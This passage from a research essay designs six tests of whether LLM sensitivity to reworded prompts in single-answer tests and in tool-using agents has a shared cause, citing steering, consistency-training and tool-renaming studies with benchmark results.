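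On the mixed account, ε should stay about the same when the scaffold changes, while *h* should vary. On the shared-cause account, a model that is sensitive to wording in ordinary questions should have a similar ε at ordinary agent steps, and these small effects should add up to the agent's actual loss. On the separate-causes account, ε should be large mainly where the agent meets something that single-answer tests lack, such as an unfamiliar label it has to match to the user's words. If the scoring account applied to agents, rewording would change how the model writes the tool call but not which action it chooses.

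Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, provide most of the method. They take a model's completed response, rename the tools throughout the prompt and the response, and have the model recalculate the probabilities of its choices without generating new text. At each decision, they compare the probability of calling each tool, or none, before and after the change:

divergence = (1/*n*) Σₜ Σₐ *p*ₜ(*a*) log(*p*ₜ(*a*) / *q*ₜ(*a*))

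Here *n* is the number of decisions, *q*ₜ(*a*) is the original probability of action *a* at decision *t*, and *p*ₜ(*a*) is its probability after the renaming. The paper uses the result to train models, but a researcher could apply the same calculation to a reworded instruction and obtain εₜ from the same probabilities.

The unchanged history is the main confound. By the third step, the agent may have written "I need to find the subscription", and that sentence would keep it working on the same task after the user's wording changed. To measure this, the researcher could record runs with both wordings and combine each history with each instruction. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time when the history and the instruction both come from "cancel my subscription", 77% when only the instruction changes, and 65% when only the history changes. Most of the effect would then come from what the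 agent had already written and found. The pauses should come at several points, because Zhang and Guo found that runs diverged slightly later after rewordings than after presentation changes.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reworded every request an agent received during a run, rather than just one. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 30% of runs that rotated three paraphrases of each request, and in 33% of matched runs without the rotation. When a program enforced the correct order of steps, it succeeded in 98% of runs with the rotation and 97% without. The test used only 64 runs, so it could have missed a ten-point difference in the first comparison by chance.

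A second test in the same paper used new rewordings from another model, and the scaffold caused failures. Its matching program mistook some requests for steps the agent had already completed and reported them to the agent as done, so the agent skipped them. When the same agent received the same rewordings without that program, it interpreted them correctly. Software around the model can therefore make an agent sensitive to wording, so a researcher should check which component misinterpreted the request before drawing conclusions about the model.

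### Test 4: strengthen the task signal inside the agent

Yang and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by strengthening lexical task heads, the components whose output names the task. Researchers could try the same repair in an agent by recording these heads' average output on single questions about cancelling subscriptions, then inserting a stronger version of that output whenever an agent told to "end my plan" chooses an action.

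On the shared-cause account, this signal should repair the agent as well as the single answers, while on the separate-causes account it should repair only the answers. On the mixed account, it should correct the agent's early choices, but the gain in final success should depend on the scaffold. On the scoring account, the single answers should contain few real errors to repair once graders judge them by meaning.

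A stronger signal might help a weak agent with any instruction, so the researcher also has to make the same change in runs with the original wording. Suppose the stronger signal raises success from 50% to 65% on reworded instructions and from 70% to 72% on the originals. Only the 13-point difference between the two gains is evidence that it repairs an effect of wording. Signals from an unrelated task would provide another check.

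Applying one signal throughout a run could also do harm, because an agent has to move between subtasks. A strong "cancel" signal might make the agent cancel the subscription before checking the customer's identity.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a related kind of intervention carries over from single responses to longer interactions. They used examples of single responses to find directions in the hidden state associated with calling a tool, declining to call one or asking for missing information. They then pushed three models' hidden states in those directions, both for single decisions and in 600 multi-turn conversations, but did not reword the requests.

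A larger gain in conversations did not come with a larger gain in single decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method that helped most in conversations raised success in them from 3.0% to 7.0%, but raised correct single decisions only from 25.7% to 25.8%. In Qwen3-8B, the best method for conversations raised success in them from 8.3% to 10.5% and correct single decisions from 32.0% to 40.3%. Gemma-2-9B succeeded in about three conversations without the intervention and seven with it, too few to support any conclusion.

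A failed intervention would also be hard to interpret. When Cai and colleagues used internal signals to impose simple rules such as writing in lower case, the best methods succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, while written instructions succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. An agent might fail to improve because the method is weak. The researcher would first have to show that the same signal repairs the same model's answers to reworded single questions.

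A simpler alternative is to increase every head's attention to the instruction. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that this matched or outperformed other interventions on 15 tasks. It doesn't require searching for task heads, which would help in an agent's long prompt. However, it strengthens the influence of the user's exact words as well as the task they describe, so it might make an agent depend even more on finding a "plan" label.

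### Test 5: train on single answers and test the agent

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes two forms. One trains the model to give the answer it would have given to a plain version of the prompt, and the other trains it to reproduce the internal activity that the plain version causes.

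A developer could train a model to answer single questions consistently when they are reworded, then measure how much rewording lowers the score of an agent built on it. A control model would get the same questions and the same amount of training, but without the consistency objective. If the cause is shared, the agent should also become steadier. If the causes are separate, only the single answers should improve. On the mixed account, the agent's early choices should become steadier, but the final gain should vary between scaffolds. On the scoring account, the model may learn only to write its answers in a form that the grader accepts.

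Tajdini and colleagues ran a version of this experiment that changed the tools instead of rewording the instructions. They trained small models to call tools correctly when the tools had neutral names, appeared in a different order and came with inferior copies. They also trained one group of models to give equivalent tools the same probability across these versions. They tested the models on single calls with other changes, such as typing errors in the request or a cheaper copy of the correct tool, and then on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

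The table gives accuracy on single calls and average scores on τ²-bench, both out of 100. "Changed" is the average over three groups of changes that were not part of training.

| Model and test | Standard training | Varied tools | Varied tools and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, single calls, original | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, single calls, changed | 40.6 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, single calls, original | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
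| Qwen3.5-4B, single calls, changed | 76.4 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, airline agent, original | 76.0 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, airline agent, changed | 73.4 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, retail agent, original | 66.7 | 58.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, retail agent, changed | 64.0 | 56.9 | 56.3 |

Most of the gain on single calls came without the consistency objective, which added only 1.9 of the 15.5 points gained by Qwen2.5-3B. The agent did not clearly benefit. It lost less when the tools changed, but it scored lower than with standard training in every row. The agent results are also imprecise. The margins of error are 12 to 14 points for the original airline tasks, and each version was trained only once.

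Of the changes tested, typing errors were the closest to rewording. They lowered the 3B model's score by 4.6 points after standard training and 4.4 points after consistency training, and the figures for the 4B model were almost the same. Consistency training, which taught the models to treat renamed tools alike, therefore did little to protect even single calls from typing errors in the request.

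Training on single calls does not have to harm an agent. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 20.2% on multi-turn tasks after training on single calls and 15.9% after training on longer interactions. These figures also come from single training runs, but they suggest that a developer could train on single answers without making the agent too weak to test.

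Consistency training may not even carry over from one single-answer task to another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) compared several methods in four models. Training a model to produce matching outputs or hidden states for different phrasings helped on material like the training data but did not reliably reduce sensitivity on the test tasks. However, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites an earlier method that raised accuracy on unseen phrasings by an average of 2.5% over ordinary instruction training.

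Before testing the agent, a developer should check that the training makes the model less sensitive to wording on new single-answer tasks. If it doesn't, the training's failure to help the agent is not evidence for or against a shared cause.

Sadrieh's own methods look more promising for this purpose. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters up or down, and for 57% of them, at least two phrasings of the same task pushed in opposite directions. The methods resolve these conflicts, and one does so by following the direction in which most phrasings push. When training changed all of the model's parameters, the methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

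A positive result for the agent would still need to be compared with the control model's result, since training might improve the agent's general ability. The result would be more convincing if the agent improved most on the rewordings that had caused errors in single answers before training.

### Test 6: compare which changes do the most harm

Changing the layout of a prompt moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in Sclar and colleagues' single-answer tests. In *AgentDiff*, rewordings changed answers about 20 percentage points more often than presentation changes did. Comparing these results doesn't support the conclusion that single answers are sensitive mainly to format and agents mainly to wording, a difference that would be evidence for separate causes. One reason is that about half of the *AgentDiff* results come from single-answer tests.

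The models were very different. Within *AgentDiff*, the gap between rewordings and presentation changes was 13.0 points for capable models on tasks within their reach, but −1.6 points for weak models or difficult mathematics. An old model such as LLaMA-2-13B might belong with the weaker ones. So which type of change does more harm could depend on capability, even if the setting made no difference. This split is uncertain too, because the gaps in the extra model that Zhang and Guo tested were only 1.1 and 0.4 points.

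The two studies also scored answers differently. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked candidate answers by probability, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues say exaggerate sensitivity. Zhang and Guo extracted final answers, simplified mathematical expressions and used a judge for open questions. Zhang and Guo also counted every changed answer, while the 76-point figure from Sclar and colleagues is the largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts on any task.

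The kinds of change are also hard to match by size. Zhang and Guo measured how much of the text each change altered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Formatting averaged 0.08, paraphrases 0.48 and added irrelevant sentences 0.49. When they matched the groups on this measure, the matched sample probably contained few formatting changes similar in size to a paraphrase. Their main result may therefore apply more to reordered and added sentences than to layout.

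Studies of agents also disagree about which disturbances do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording was more harmful than tool faults. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found the reverse in seven models, with average scores of 0.77 after changes to the user's request and 0.69 after faults in the running environment. Corrupted or incomplete tool results did the most harm. The strength of each disturbance may explain the disagreement, since Rabanser and colleagues used mild faults.

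Changes to tool names also had very different effects. In *ToolRobustBench*, changes to the tool interface did the least harm, with scores averaging 0.92. But when Tajdini and colleagues renamed a shopping agent's two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", its score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The agent had learned from recorded trajectories that used the original names. After further training with changed names, it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press".

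The way a study summarises repeated runs can also change the ranking. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), injected tool errors hardly changed the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts, but lowered the share they completed all three times by up to 24 percentage points. A researcher who counted only the best attempt would rank tool errors as almost harmless.

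A proper test would apply the same wording changes to the same items in both settings, use one model, grade every answer by meaning and subtract run-to-run variation. The shared-cause account predicts that ranking the changes by how much they harm performance will give a similar order in both settings. The separate-causes account predicts that some changes, such as replaced object names, will do serious damage only in agents. On the mixed account, the ranking should be similar for the agent's first actions but may differ for final success. If the scoring account is right, formatting changes should lower single-answer scores much less once the answers are graded by meaning. A similar ranking would be weak evidence for a shared cause, because a change that makes a request harder to read may harm performance in any setting.

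### Which results would be decisive?

The table sets out what each account predicts.

| Test | Shared cause | Separate causes | Mixed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation across models | Positive at equal capability | Near zero | Positive, but varies with the scaffold | Disappears after grading by meaning |
| 2. Same items in each setting | The same rewordings do harm in all | Harm mainly in the agent, less with full information | Similar early changes, different final losses | Loss in single answers mostly disappears |
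| 3. Wording changed at one step | Small effects at ordinary steps add up to the loss | Large effects at agent-specific steps | Similar effects on each choice, different consequences by scaffold | Same action, written differently |
| 4. Stronger task signal | Repairs answers and agents | Repairs only answers | Repairs early choices, final gain varies | Few real errors to repair in answers |
| 5. Consistency training | Agent becomes steadier too | Only single answers become steadier | Steadier early choices, final gain varies | Mainly improves the form of answers |
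| 6. Kinds of change | Similar order of harm | Different order | Similar for first actions, may differ for final success | Formatting does much less harm after regrading |

The best evidence for a shared cause would be three results from the same model and tasks. First, the rewordings that harm the model's direct answers would also harm the agent, by more than the variation between reruns. Second, the effects measured at single steps would add up to the agent's total drop in performance. Third, a task signal taken from single answers would improve the agent's reworded runs more than its original ones. Without the third result, the same difficult phrases might be triggering two different weaknesses.

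Separate causes would be the better explanation if the model reliably answered the reworded questions when given all the relevant information, but the agent still failed at particular points, such as matching "plan" to an entry in the account. Removing the agent-specific condition, for instance by listing every entry at the start, should then prevent most of these failures. If the failures continued, some other part of the agent would have to be causing them, and the researcher would need to rule out the scaffold's own matching rules first.

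The clearest support for the mixed account would come from running one model in two scaffolds and finding that rewording changes the same share of choices in both, but many more of those changes lead to failure in one than in the other. The scoring account would hold for single answers if, with grading by meaning, rewording changed results no more than rerunning the same prompt does. Any sensitivity remaining in the agent would then need its own explanation.
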